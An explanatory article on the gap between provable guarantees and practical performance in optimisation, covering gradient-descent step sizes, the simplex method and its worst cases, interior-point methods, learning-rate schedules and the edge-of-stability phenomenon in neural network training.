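# Provable and empirically successful methods in machine learning: why proofs often fail to transfer to practice

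## What does a proof about a learning method promise?

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data. A model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training method changes them until the model fits a set of examples. Some researchers judge training methods by proving theorems about how fast or how accurately they work, and others by testing them in experiments. The two assessments often differ, and methods with better theorems have repeatedly performed worse in practice than methods with weaker theorems or none.

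Dimitri Bertsekas, who wrote influential books on numerical optimisation, described two attitudes to analysing algorithms. Some people treat the analysis as a mathematical subject and value general statements and elegant proofs. Others think it isn't worth the trouble, because experiments have to verify the algorithm anyway. Mark Schmidt quoted both views in *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026), a tutorial at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In 2015 Schmidt thought the two views were coming together, but he now calls the gap between them enormous.

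### Training as minimisation

Training needs a score for how badly the model fits. That score is the loss, and it is usually an average:

f(w) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(w)

Here w is the list of the model's parameters, n is the number of training examples, and fᵢ(w) measures the model's error on example i. Training the model means looking for a w that makes f(w) small.

Gradient descent, which goes back to Cauchy in 1847, does this in repeated steps. The gradient ∇f(w) is the vector of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. So the method moves the other way:

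wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − α ∇f(wₖ)

The number α is the step size, or learning rate. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that the user chooses rather than one learned during training, and it is often the hyperparameter that matters most.

Computing an exact gradient requires a pass through every training example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the gradient on one random example or a small batch, which is noisy but correct on average. With a billion examples, a one-example step takes a billionth as much computation as an exact one. Most deep learning uses SGD or a descendant of it such as Adam. These update rules are called optimisers.

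Much of the theory concerns convex functions. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. Any point where a convex function has zero slope is a lowest point. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and theorems about it usually guarantee less. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, describes the usual goal as finding an approximate stationary point, where the gradient is small on average. Such a point may be far from the best parameters.

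### The descent lemma

How large can α be? The textbook answer rests on one assumption, that the gradient cannot change too abruptly. Formally, there is a number L such that ‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖ ≤ L‖v − w‖ for all v and w. This L is the smoothness constant, the largest curvature of f in any direction at any point. The descent lemma follows from it:

f(v) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w) + (L/2)‖v − w‖²

In words, the loss at v is at most what the slope at w predicts, plus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. Now let v be the point that gradient descent reaches from w. The slope term becomes −α‖∇f(w)‖², the penalty becomes (α²L/2)‖∇f(w)‖², and together they give

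f(wₖ₊₁) ≤ f(wₖ) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f(wₖ)‖²

If the gradient is not zero, the loss must fall whenever the bracket is positive, which is true for any step below the safe limit of 2/L. The guaranteed decrease is largest at α = 1/L, where α(1 − αL/2) peaks and the loss falls by at least ‖∇f(wₖ)‖²/(2L). Textbooks call 1/L the "optimal" step, in the sense that it gives the best guarantee for the next step when L is all we know about the function.

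With SGD the right-hand side gains a term, α²Lσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the random gradients. The gradient shrinks near a minimum but the noise may not, so this term can eventually outweigh the decrease from the gradient term unless α shrinks too, which is why people use step size schedules.

A function of two parameters shows what the lemma leaves out:

f(a, b) = ½(100a² + b²)

The loss surface is a long valley, a hundred times more curved across (a) than along (b), so L = 100 and the "optimal" step size α is 0.01. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a by 1 − 100α and b by 1 − α. At α = 0.01, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 1 per cent a step and needs about 460 steps to fall a hundredfold.

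Some other step sizes do better. At α = 0.0198, just under the safe limit, a overshoots and swings from side to side, but both parameters shrink by about 2 per cent a step and 230 steps are enough. At 0.021, just over the limit, the swings in a grow by 10 per cent each time and the method diverges. However, a step of 0.01 followed by a step of 1, fifty times the safe limit, reaches the minimum exactly, because the first step sets a to zero and the second does the same for b. Choosing these steps requires knowing the curvatures, and nobody knows those of a real network that well. The example shows that the lemma gives a safe step, but that this step can be much slower than the best sequence of steps.

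### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a theorem stating that a method reaches a given result, using a given amount of computation or data, on every problem that meets stated assumptions. It has four parts: the class of problems covered (such as smooth convex functions), further assumptions about the set-up (such as a step size of 1/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes, and random gradients that equal the true gradient on average), the quantity bounded, and the computation or data counted. Changing any of the four can greatly change what is guaranteed.

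In the same valley, gradient descent starting at a = 0 and b = 1 with step 0.01 takes about 460 steps to bring b to 0.01. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (Wright, 2025) gives three standard theorems that all cover this run. In the table, T is the number of steps, w* is the minimum, f* is the loss there, and μ is the smallest curvature, which is 1 here.

| Class of problems | Quantity bounded | Bound after T steps | Steps until the bound meets the target |
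|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, loss cannot fall below f* | Smallest gradient length so far | √(2L(f(w₀) − f*)/T) | 1,000,000 |
| Smooth and convex | Loss above the minimum | L‖w₀ − w*‖²/(2T) | 1,000,000 |
| Smooth, curvature at least μ everywhere | Loss above the minimum | (1 − μ/L)ᵀ (f(w₀) − f*) | about 920 |

All three theorems are true. The first two overestimate the real figure by a factor of about two thousand, because they must also cover functions with directions far flatter than b. The third assumes that no direction is flatter than μ, and its bound is within a factor of two.

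The assumptions behind a bound deserve as much suspicion as the bound itself. A common one is that the gradient's length never exceeds some fixed number G. This simplifies proofs, but Shulgin points out that it fails even for quadratics, whose gradients grow without limit with distance from the minimum. The assumption can also hide the effect being studied. Many practitioners clip gradients, which means they cap the gradient's length before taking a step. If a theorem assumes bounded gradients and the cap is above the bound, the cap never acts, so the theorem shows nothing about the effect of clipping. Shulgin recommends analysing the procedure people actually run instead of a convenient proxy.

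Step counts in a theorem can be misleading because steps count equally whether they use an exact gradient or a one-example gradient, although the exact gradient takes n times as much computation on a dataset of n examples. Theorists therefore often count oracle calls, where a call is one request for a unit of information, such as one random gradient.

An asymptotic result describes where a method ends up as the number of steps T goes to infinity, while a finite-time result bounds the error after a given T. Simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse solutions less often as it runs, provably converges to the global optimum in the limit. A commenter on *Provably considered harmful*, a Mathematics and Computation blog post against loose use of the word "provably", cited this as a clear theorem with unclear practical consequences. Training stops when the budget runs out, so a finite-time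 bound is the useful kind, provided its constants are not too large.

The bounds in the table are upper bounds, which guarantee that a method will do no worse. A lower bound applies to a whole family of methods and means that some problem in the class requires at least a certain number of calls from every one of them. Theorists call a method optimal when its upper bound matches the lower bound up to a constant. A famous example is Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which is optimal for smooth convex functions among methods that move only along combinations of the gradients they have already computed. This is worst-case analysis, which judges a method by the hardest problem in the class. It does not rank methods on a particular problem; for the valley, for example, two well-chosen steps of plain gradient descent were enough.

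### What "it works" promises

The empirical claim that a method works is also limited. It means that the method reached a good loss or test accuracy, within some budget, on the tasks practitioners tried. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training methods, specifies the target, the budget and the tasks. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 13 entries on nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and MRI reconstruction, all on the same four graphics processors. Each entry had to use a single set of hyperparameters for all tasks, apart from the batch size, and its score depended on how long it took to reach a fixed target on held-out data. On one image classification task, the target was an error rate of 22.6 per cent and the time limit was just under 21 hours.

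This is among the most careful comparisons of its kind, but the ranking still depends on the rules. The top entry, a variant of Adam that needs no step size schedule, reached the target on six of the nine tasks. Muon, a newer optimiser, came sixth, but it moves to first place if the targets are 12 per cent easier. The same algorithm written in two software frameworks reached the target on different sets of tasks. Kasimbeg and colleagues also cite work on language models in which Muon led on short runs and fell behind two rivals on longer ones. So a benchmark result covers only the tasks tested, whereas a theorem covers every problem in a defined class.

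A heuristic is a method that people use because it works in trials, without a theorem that covers that use. SGD, for example, has many theorems for convex functions but is mostly a heuristic on neural networks. Heuristics are the norm in much of computer science, so an author may want the word "provably" to set a method apart, as Peter Selinger wrote in a reply to the post on Mathematics and Computation.

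Folklore is practical knowledge that practitioners share without a proof and often without a controlled test. The custom of capping gradient length at exactly 1.0 looks like an example. There are theoretical reasons to cap the length, but they do not single out that number.

A proof-only change is a modification to a method, or an assumption about its problem, that is needed for the proof but not for the method's performance. *Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from phase retrieval, the task of recovering n unknown numbers from measurements that have lost their signs, which arises in X-ray crystallography. Earlier theory supported either plain gradient descent with a step size of order 1/n, so that the number of steps grew with n, or much larger steps with the most influential measurements trimmed from each gradient.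 Ma and colleagues skipped the trimming and used a step size of 0.1 for every problem size from n = 20 to n = 1000. The relative error fell to 10⁻⁵ within about 200 steps every time. They then proved that plain gradient descent does not need the trimming, because its path stays in a region where the loss is well behaved.

### Why practice can beat the bound

Wright gives four reasons why a method may run far faster than its bound. The assumptions may be much too cautious for most problems, or tight only in a small part of the space that the method passes through. Hard problems may be extremely rare, as they are for the simplex method in linear programming. The method may adapt as it runs, for instance by testing several step lengths, in ways that are hard to express in a proof. The problems people care about may also belong to an easier subclass. For example, simple methods easily find the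 global minima of many nonconvex losses in machine learning.

Phase retrieval is an example of both the first and last reasons. Random measurements rule out the hard instances, and the tiny step size prevented overshooting in regions the method never visited.

Wright concludes that practitioners should not choose an algorithm by its bound alone, not that they should ignore bounds. In Wright's view, experience on similar problems is the more reliable guide.

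## Why is the simplex method fast when its worst case is exponential?

Machine learning theorists often cite the simplex method for linear programming as a precedent for methods that do far better than their bounds. Researchers on sparse coding, for instance, have compared their field's heuristics with it. The method dates from the 1940s and is still one of the main ways to solve linear programs. Its worst case is exponential, so the work can double with each added variable, but this almost never happens in practice.

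### Moving from corner to corner

A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of a linear score within linear limits. For example, a factory might look for the quantities x₁, x₂ and x₃ of three products that earn the most money without using more steel or machine time than it has. Linear means that doubling a quantity doubles its effect on earnings, steel use and machine time. This is rarely exactly true of a factory, but it is often close enough.

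Each limit acts as a flat wall, and the walls enclose a solid called a polytope. If the problem has a best point, at least one corner of the polytope is a best point, so a method only needs to consider the corners. There may still be too many corners to check, since a cube in n dimensions, for example, has 2ⁿ of them.

The simplex method starts at one corner and moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a better score, a move called a pivot. At a corner of a three-dimensional polytope, three limits are tight, meaning the point touches those walls. A pivot releases one of them and slides the point along the edge until it hits another wall. The method stops when no edge improves the score, because the polytope is convex and so no other corner can be better.

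Usually several edges improve the objective, and a pivot rule chooses one. George Dantzig's original rule releases the constraint for which the objective rises fastest per unit of distance from that constraint's boundary. According to Wright, users found from the start that on real problems the number of pivots was at most a modest multiple of the number of variables.

### The Klee–Minty cube

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which Dantzig's rule does terribly. A common three-dimensional version is to maximise 100x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃, where no variable may be negative and

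x₁ ≤ 1

20x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100

200x₁ + 20x₂ + x₃ ≤ 10,000

These limits enclose a badly squashed cube. Dantzig's rule, starting with all three variables at zero, takes this route:

| Corner (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Score | Steepest rate on offer | Distance it can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| (1, 80, 0) | 900 | 100 | 1 |
| (0, 100, 0) | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| (0, 100, 8000) | 9,000 | 100 | 1 |
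| (1, 80, 8200) | 9,100 | 10 | 80 |
| (1, 0, 9800) | 9,900 | 100 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 10000) | 10,000 | none | |

In this three-variable example, the simplex method visits all eight corners. The pivot rule chooses the edge with a rate of 100 whenever it can, although that edge is only one unit long, and chooses the edge with a rate of 1 only when no other edge improves the objective. In n dimensions the same pattern takes 2ⁿ − 1 pivots. With 50 variables, a computer doing a million pivots a second would need more than 35 years.

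The best corner was next to the starting corner, and raising x₃ alone from zero to 10,000 reaches it in one pivot. A rule that compared total gains would have chosen that edge. Dantzig's rule would also have chosen it if the factory had counted x₃ in thousands, because the rate for x₃ would then have been 1,000 per unit. The slow behaviour depends on an exact arrangement of numbers and even on the units of measurement.

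Changing the pivot rule does not remove the problem. Wright reports that for each of the many other rules researchers have studied, including random ones and those in commercial software, someone has built linear programs on which the number of pivots grows exponentially or nearly so.

### A better guarantee and a slower method

A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody could prove this for the simplex method, so researchers looked for another method, and in 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time.

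The ellipsoid method starts with an ellipsoid, or stretched ball, large enough to contain all the solutions, and tests its centre. If the centre breaks a limit, every solution must lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The method discards the other half and draws a new ellipsoid around the remaining half. With m unknowns, each round multiplies the volume by about e^(−1/(2m)), a reduction of 0.05 per cent for 1,000 unknowns.

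Finding every unknown to one more decimal place requires making the ellipsoid ten times narrower in all m directions, which divides its volume by 10ᵐ. That takes about 4.6m² rounds, or 4.6 million for 1,000 unknowns. In each round the method checks all n limits, using roughly mn operations. The total is polynomial because both m² and mn are. The data have a finite number of digits, so once the ellipsoid is small enough, rounding gives the exact answer.

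But the shrinkage per round hardly depends on the problem. An easy linear program takes about as many rounds as a hard one, so the bound is also the typical running time. According to Wright, the method was much slower than simplex on practical problems and had a negligible effect on computing in practice. It also needed increasingly precise arithmetic as it ran.

### Interior-point methods

Narendra Karmarkar announced another polynomial method in 1984, and this one ran much faster than its bound. It moves through the interior of the polytope instead of along the edges. At every step it rescales the variables so that the current point is far from the boundary, which leaves room for a long move. The early claim that it could compete with simplex did not hold up, but it led to a decade of work on what are now called interior-point methods. Good software appeared by the end of the 1980s.

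Most of these methods follow a curve called the central path. Suppose we add to the objective a penalty, weighted by μ, that becomes infinite at the walls of the polytope. When μ is large, the best point lies deep inside the polytope. As μ falls towards zero, the best point moves along the central path to a solution of the original problem. An interior-point method repeatedly lowers μ and solves a set of linear equations to get back near the path.

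Cautious methods multiply μ by 1 − c/√n at each step, where n is the number of variables and c is a constant. They stay close to the path, and the number of steps they need for each extra digit of accuracy is of order √n. Bolder methods cut μ by a large fraction and stray further from the path, and their bounds can be as bad as n². Wright reports that the most successful method in practice is closest to the ones with the n² bound, while those with the √n bound are somewhat slower. With 10,000 variables, a cautious method lowers μ by only c per cent per step on every problem, whereas a bolder one can lower it faster when the problem is easy.

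The setting γ, which controls how far a method may stray, shows the same conflict. Smaller values allow more freedom. For one simple method, the bound on the number of steps contains the factor (1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)), which is 6 at γ = 0.5 and about 1,000 at γ = 0.001. According to Wright, 0.001 gives the better results. Choosing γ to minimise the bound would therefore make the program slower.

Almost all interior-point software uses a version by Sanjay Mehrotra, whose heuristics make it faster without improving the worst-case bound. Competition from interior-point methods also pushed the sellers of simplex software to improve their products greatly.

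### Attempts to explain the speed of simplex

The first explanations analysed the average case instead of the worst case. Borgwardt assumed that the columns of numbers defining the problem point in random directions, all equally likely, and proved that a variant of simplex then needs a polynomial number of pivots on average, of order m²n^(1/(m−1)) for m equations in n variables. Wright thinks this has little relevance to practice. Each constraint in a real linear program involves only a few of the variables, so most of the coefficients are zero, which is not true of columns that point in random directions.

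In 2004, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng combined worst-case and average-case analysis in a method called smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses any linear program, and Gaussian noise then slightly changes every coefficient and bound in the constraints. The noise has a standard deviation of σ times the largest Euclidean norm of any constraint row, including its bound. Spielman and Teng proved that the expected number of pivots is polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/σ. Their theorem covers the shadow-vertex rule, which projects the polytope onto a plane and follows the outline of its shadow.

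In the Klee–Minty cube above, the third row is the longest, with a length of about 10,000. So even σ = 0.001 adds noise of about 10 to every number, including both sides of x₁ ≤ 1, which destroys the arrangement that made Dantzig's rule take so many steps. The theorem shows that something similar happens to every bad example for the shadow-vertex rule.

The original bound was still far too large to be a useful prediction. It grew as σ⁻³⁰, which at σ = 0.001 is a factor of 10⁹⁰. Later work has reduced this to σ^(−1/2), a factor of about 32, and has matched it with examples that need that many pivots. But the noise remains unrealistic because it turns all the zeros into small random numbers. Wright's complaint about average-case analysis therefore applies here too. The problem someone needs to solve may also be hard even if the problems near it are easy.

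Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, still describes it as much faster than theory can explain. *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (Huiberts, 2026) presents a different approach, by-the-book analysis, which Bach, Black, Huiberts and co-authors published in 2025. It models the software as well as the problem, using assumptions from the software's user manuals. For example, the manuals include advice to keep numbers within a moderate range and specify how far a solution may overstep a limit and still count as valid. Solvers also deliberately shift the limits slightly, which is called perturbation. Under assumptions of this kind, the simplex method provably runs in polynomial time.

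This follows the same principle as Shulgin's advice on clipping, but it narrows the guarantee to software with these features and inputs that follow the manual's advice. A polynomial bound may also still be far above the modest multiple of n that users see. Even so, this explanation seems the most convincing of the three, because one can check every assumption against a real solver.

### The results of November 2026

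On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released two proofs by an internal AI model that settled the main open questions about the worst case. One proof concerns the diameter of a polytope, which is the number of edges on the shortest route between its two most distant corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of faces minus the dimension. An ordinary cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. If Hirsch had been right, short routes would always exist, which would help explain why simplex needs so few pivots. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) also gives this as a reason for the conjecture's fame.

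Francisco Santos found a counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture in 2010, but its diameter was only 5 per cent over the conjectured limit. It did not disprove the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some polynomial in the number of faces and the dimension bounds the diameter of every polytope. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. OpenAI's proof, which the proof assistant Lean has checked, shows that the conjecture is false because there are families of polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any fixed power of the number of faces.

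Each pivot crosses one edge, so simplex needs at least as many pivots as there are edges on the shortest route from the starting corner to the best one. If those two corners are as far apart as possible on such a polytope, every possible pivot rule needs more than polynomially many pivots, including random rules and even one given the best corner in advance. The Klee–Minty cube was much weaker evidence against simplex, because its best corner was one edge from the start and only the pivot rule's choice of edges made the path long.

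The conclusion holds only for a simplex method that visits exact corners of the original polytope. Huiberts points out in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that real solvers don't do this. A solver that perturbs the limits walks along a slightly different polytope, which need not have the long routes, and the by-the-book result already showed that this version is polynomial. Together the two theorems prove that perturbation, long used as a practical trick, makes the method faster in the worst case. Huiberts also gives the dimension of the smallest polytope in OpenAI's construction as 10^(10¹⁹), a number with ten billion billion digits, so no one will ever meet such a linear program in practice.

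OpenAI's second proof answers the question of whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, one whose number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and limits alone. The ellipsoid and interior-point methods left this open because their step counts also grow with the number of digits in the data. The question was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of great unsolved problems in mathematics. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, describes the companion paper as a 58-page construction of a deterministic algorithm of this kind, with its key claims also formalised in Lean.

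Developers have little reason to change their solvers because of the new algorithm. Solvers normally store numbers in 64 bits, which limits them to about sixteen digits, so the dependence on the number of digits that the algorithm removes was not what made them slow. A recent change that did matter came from first-order methods, which researchers have revived since 2021. These methods only multiply the table of coefficients by vectors, so they suit graphics processors. The bound on their number of steps contains a constant that Wright calls almost always extremely large, but after many practical refinements they compete with the best solvers on very large problems, where the older methods run short of memory.

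### Constants that order notation hides

A bound of order n^2.25 leaves out a constant factor, and matrix multiplication shows how much that factor can matter. The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n matrices with about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 by using seven products of blocks where the schoolbook method uses eight, and later work lowered it to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, and on 24 November it proved that no method can have a smaller exponent. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be made as close to 9/4 as one likes, but calls it "galactic" because the hidden constants are enormous. If the constant were 10¹², the algorithm would beat the schoolbook method only for matrices with more than 10¹⁶ rows. Numerical software mostly uses the schoolbook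 method, reorganised in blocks that suit the processor's memory, and sometimes adds a few levels of Strassen's. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, expects the new result to leave practical computing unchanged.

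## Why do the step sizes that theory recommends train neural networks badly?

For training neural networks with SGD, theory recommends either a constant step size of about 1/L or one that shrinks from the first update. Practitioners get much better results from step sizes that stay large for most of the run, often larger than the descent lemma allows.

### Textbook schedules

A schedule is a rule for changing the step size during training. The oldest one for SGD comes from Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who in 1951 analysed step sizes such as αₖ = γ/k, where k counts the steps and γ is a constant. They required the step sizes to add up to infinity, so that the method can reach the minimum from any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the noise in the gradients eventually averages out. Step sizes of γ/k meet both conditions. If the curvature is at least μ everywhere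 and the user sets γ = 1/μ, the error after T steps shrinks like 1/T, the best possible worst-case rate. Step sizes proportional to 1/√k give a slower rate, 1/√T, but the proof does not need μ and covers many more kinds of problem.

In his ICML tutorial, Mark Schmidt describes steps that shrink from the start as usually terrible in practice. The valley from the first section, f(a, b) = ½(100a² + b²), shows one reason, even with exact gradients. Shrinking b a hundredfold took about 460 steps with a constant step size of 0.01, but it takes about 53,000 with step size 0.01/√k and about 10²⁰⁰ with 0.01/k. For step size γ/k, the theoretically optimal γ is 1/μ = 1, but this makes the early steps far too long for the steep direction. Unless a starts at exactly zero, its magnitude grows by a factor of 5 × 10²⁸ in the first 49 steps before it begins to shrink.

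Practitioners usually raise the step size from near zero over the first part of the run, which is called warm-up. They then lower it to near zero, either immediately or after holding it constant for a while. With T steps in total, the step size at step k is α(1 − k/T) under linear decay and ½α(1 + cos(πk/T)) under cosine decay. The table gives the step size as a share of its starting value in a run of 10,000 steps without warm-up.

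| Point in the run | 1/k | 1/√k | Linear | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1% | 10% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10 per cent | 0.1% | 3.2% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 per cent | 0.02% | 1.4% | 50% | 50% |
| 90 per cent | 0.01% | 1.1% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Average over the run | 0.1% | 2% | 50% | 50% |

The average step under linear decay is 25 times the average under 1/√k. Yet theorists have proved that the final parameters under linear decay reach the same worst-case rate as under 1/√k, which is 1/√T. A constant step proportional to 1/√T also reaches this rate.

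### The two phases of SGD

In the SGD version of the descent lemma, the gradient lowers the loss and the noise raises it. The loss falls on average as long as

α < (2/L) · 1/(1 + σ²/‖∇f(wₖ)‖²)

where σ² is the variance of the random gradients. Early in training the gradient is usually long compared with the noise, so the limit is close to 2/L and SGD behaves much like exact gradient descent. Schmidt calls this the gradient-dominated phase. As the gradient shrinks, the noise takes over. By the time σ² is 99 times the squared length of the gradient, the limit has fallen to 0.02/L, and a constant step makes the loss bounce around without improving. This is the noise-dominated phase, in which a smaller step does help.

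Shrinking the step size helps once noise dominates the gradient, but a schedule that decays from the start also shrinks it before then, which only slows training. The textbook analysis is also designed to guarantee exact convergence, which requires the step size to shrink towards zero. In machine learning, training only has to get close enough to a solution that test error stops improving, and a small enough constant step size can reach any such target.

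Nobody knows during a run when the gradient-dominated phase ends, because measuring the exact gradient and the noise takes too much computation. The boundary also depends on the batch size, since averaging the gradient over B examples divides σ² by B. GPT-3 used batches of about 3 million tokens, and Schmidt puts more recent language models at around 100 million. With batches this large, the gradient-dominated phase lasts longer, and decaying the step size early wastes more of the run.

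A recent schedule called warm-up–stable–decay avoids the problem by trial and error. After the warm-up, the user holds the step size constant, occasionally saves a copy of the model, and tries a short decay from that copy. If the result isn't good enough, training resumes from the saved copy with the large step size. Schmidt calls this a favourite among step size ideas for SGD.

Decaying the step size late in training can help even without noise. Suppose a run in the valley starts from a = b = 1 with a step of exactly 2/L = 0.02. The steep coordinate a flips between 1 and −1 without shrinking, while b falls by 2 per cent a step. The loss stays at about 50 for 228 steps. Then a single step of 0.01 sets a to zero, and the loss drops a millionfold. The drop is this large because the earlier steps had already shrunk b to about 0.01, though the loss barely showed it.

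Researchers have tried for almost 70 years to make SGD adjust its own step size. Some recent methods, which test candidate steps on each batch and let the loss rise occasionally, have trained networks without a warm-up. They work best when the model can fit every training example, because the gradient noise then vanishes near the solution. Language models can't do this, since a sentence rarely has only one correct next word. In Schmidt's experience, automatic methods still tend to perform worse than a simple schedule with tuned hyperparameters.

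### Four levels of analysis

Schmidt sorts theories of the step size into four levels by how much they take into account. Most of the theory is at level 1, where the analysis covers one step and uses only the global L. This gives the safe limit of 2/L and the "optimal" step size of 1/L. Zhang (2022) notes in a doctoral thesis, *Optimization Theory and Machine Learning Practice*, that most upper and lower bounds in this framework already match but rarely lead to faster algorithms than practitioners find.

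Level 2 replaces the global L with the curvature near the current parameters, or keeps L and plans several steps together. Using local curvature can allow much longer steps, as in logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each example contributes curvature of p(1 − p)‖x‖², where x is its list of features and p is the probability the model gives to its correct label. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, where it is 0.25, and the usual estimate of L uses this value for every example. Once the model gives every correct label a probability of at least 99 per cent, the factor is at most 0.0099, so a step 25 times longer is about as safe.

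For a single example with ‖x‖ = 1, the usual estimate is L = 0.25, so the recommended step is 4. When the model gives the correct label probability p = 0.99, the gradient has length 0.01, and a step of 4 raises that label's score from 4.60 to 4.64. A step based on the local curvature raises it to about 5.6. At p = 0.999 the recommended step is 250 times smaller than the one based on local curvature, and this factor grows without limit as p approaches 1. A theorem that uses the global L still holds there, but its L comes from the curvature near p = 0.5, where training began.

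Level 3 also accounts for the direction of the current gradient, which may not be the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. This is why a step of 1 could finish the run in the valley once a was zero. Level 4 chooses all the steps together to make the final loss as low as possible, even if some of them raise it on the way. Almost nobody can calculate such a schedule. Training a model with many schedules and keeping the best is a crude way to look for one and takes a lot of computation. Schmidt places most practice at this level.

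### Long steps and silver steps

Some level 2 theory covers steps longer than 2/L, the safe limit for a constant step. Benjamin Grimmer proved that, for smooth convex functions, certain repeating cycles of steps have better bounds than constant steps even though some steps in the cycle exceed this limit. One cycle is 1.5/L, 4.9/L, 1.5/L. In a direction with curvature L, these steps multiply the error by −0.5, −3.9 and −0.5, or −0.975 over the whole cycle, so the short steps slightly more than offset the overshoot of the long one. The average step is about 2.6/L. A longer cycle of seven steps contains a step of 12/L.

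Jason Altschuler and Pablo Parrilo improved the exponent of the bound with a schedule they named after the silver ratio, 1 + √2. In units of 1/L, the steps begin 1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41, 6.83, with ever longer steps at ever longer intervals. On smooth convex functions, the error bound is of order 1/T for a constant step and about 1/T^1.27 for the silver schedule. Making the guaranteed error 1,000 times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many steps with a constant step size, 230 times as many with the silver schedule and 32 times as many with Nesterov's accelerated method. Step sizes alone can therefore speed up gradient descent, which many theorists had not expected.

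Schmidt calls the theory impressive but reports that the schedules don't work well in practice. They still rely on the global L, so they miss the gains from local curvature and from the direction of the gradient, which can be far larger than the proven gain. In the logistic example, local curvature alone justified a factor of 25. SGD adds another problem: the noise term in the descent lemma grows with the square of the step, so a step of 12/L adds 144 times as much noise as a step of 1/L.

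### The edge of stability

In neural networks, the curvature along the training path depends partly on the step size, whereas Levels 1 and 2 treat curvature as a property of the problem that should guide the choice of step. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured this dependence by training networks with exact gradients and tracking the sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction at the current parameters. In one experiment, a small network learned to classify 5,000 images with a step size of 0.01, for which the safe limit on sharpness is 2/0.01 = 200.

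The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The parameters then began to swing along the steepest direction, a little further each time, just as in the valley with a step of 0.021. After about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. The method would have diverged on a quadratic function, but here the loss started to fall again, unevenly though reliably, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in a similar run made the sharpness start rising at once towards the new limit. The same pattern appeared in eleven small architectures, a transformer trained on text and standard image networks.

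Keeping the step size within the stability limit, which is 2 divided by the sharpness, can make training much slower. In an experiment on VGG, an image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228 along the path that training would follow with infinitely small steps. A step size that stays within the limit along this whole path must be below 0.0009, and training then needs at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training finished in 329 steps. A fixed step size based on the sharpness at the start also clearly beat the rule of setting the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness at every step.

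Proofs that rely on the descent lemma need the curvature along the training path to stay below 2/α for step size α, but in these results it rose to that limit and slightly past it at any reasonable step size. This holds exactly only for full-batch training. With SGD, the curvature does not settle at a predictable value, although larger steps and smaller batches both lead to flatter regions.

Why doesn't the method diverge? A function of two variables shows the mechanism:

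f(x, y) = ½yx²

Here y is the curvature in the x direction. With a step size of 0.1 the limit is 20, so if y starts at 21, x overshoots and its swings grow by 10 per cent a step. But the slope in the y direction is ½x², so every step also lowers y by 0.05x². This decrease is negligible while x is 0.1, but by the time x reaches about 1.5, the swings have pushed the curvature y below 20. They then die away, leaving y at about 19.

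Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain how this works in real networks. When the parameters sit a distance x from the centre of the swing, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. The usual quadratic approximation leaves it out. So each step also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness, and it does so more strongly when the swings are large. Averaging over the swings gives a smooth path that they call the central flow:

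dw/dt = −α[∇f(w) + ½v∇S(w)]

Here v is the average squared size of the swings. At the edge of stability the sharpness stays at 2/α, and only one value of v keeps it there when a single direction is unstable, so v can be calculated instead of fitted. In a test on a vision transformer, the calculated v matched the measured swings, and the central flow stayed close to the real path for thousands of steps. The loss along the flow falls smoothly even when the actual loss jumps, which explains how training can progress through steps that raise the loss.

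The central flow predicts what a method will do but does not guarantee it. Its derivation is informal, it covers only exact gradients, and it does not explain why sharpness rises. Theorists have since proved parts of this account for particular functions. For example, *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses bifurcation theory, the mathematics of systems whose behaviour changes when a parameter crosses a threshold.

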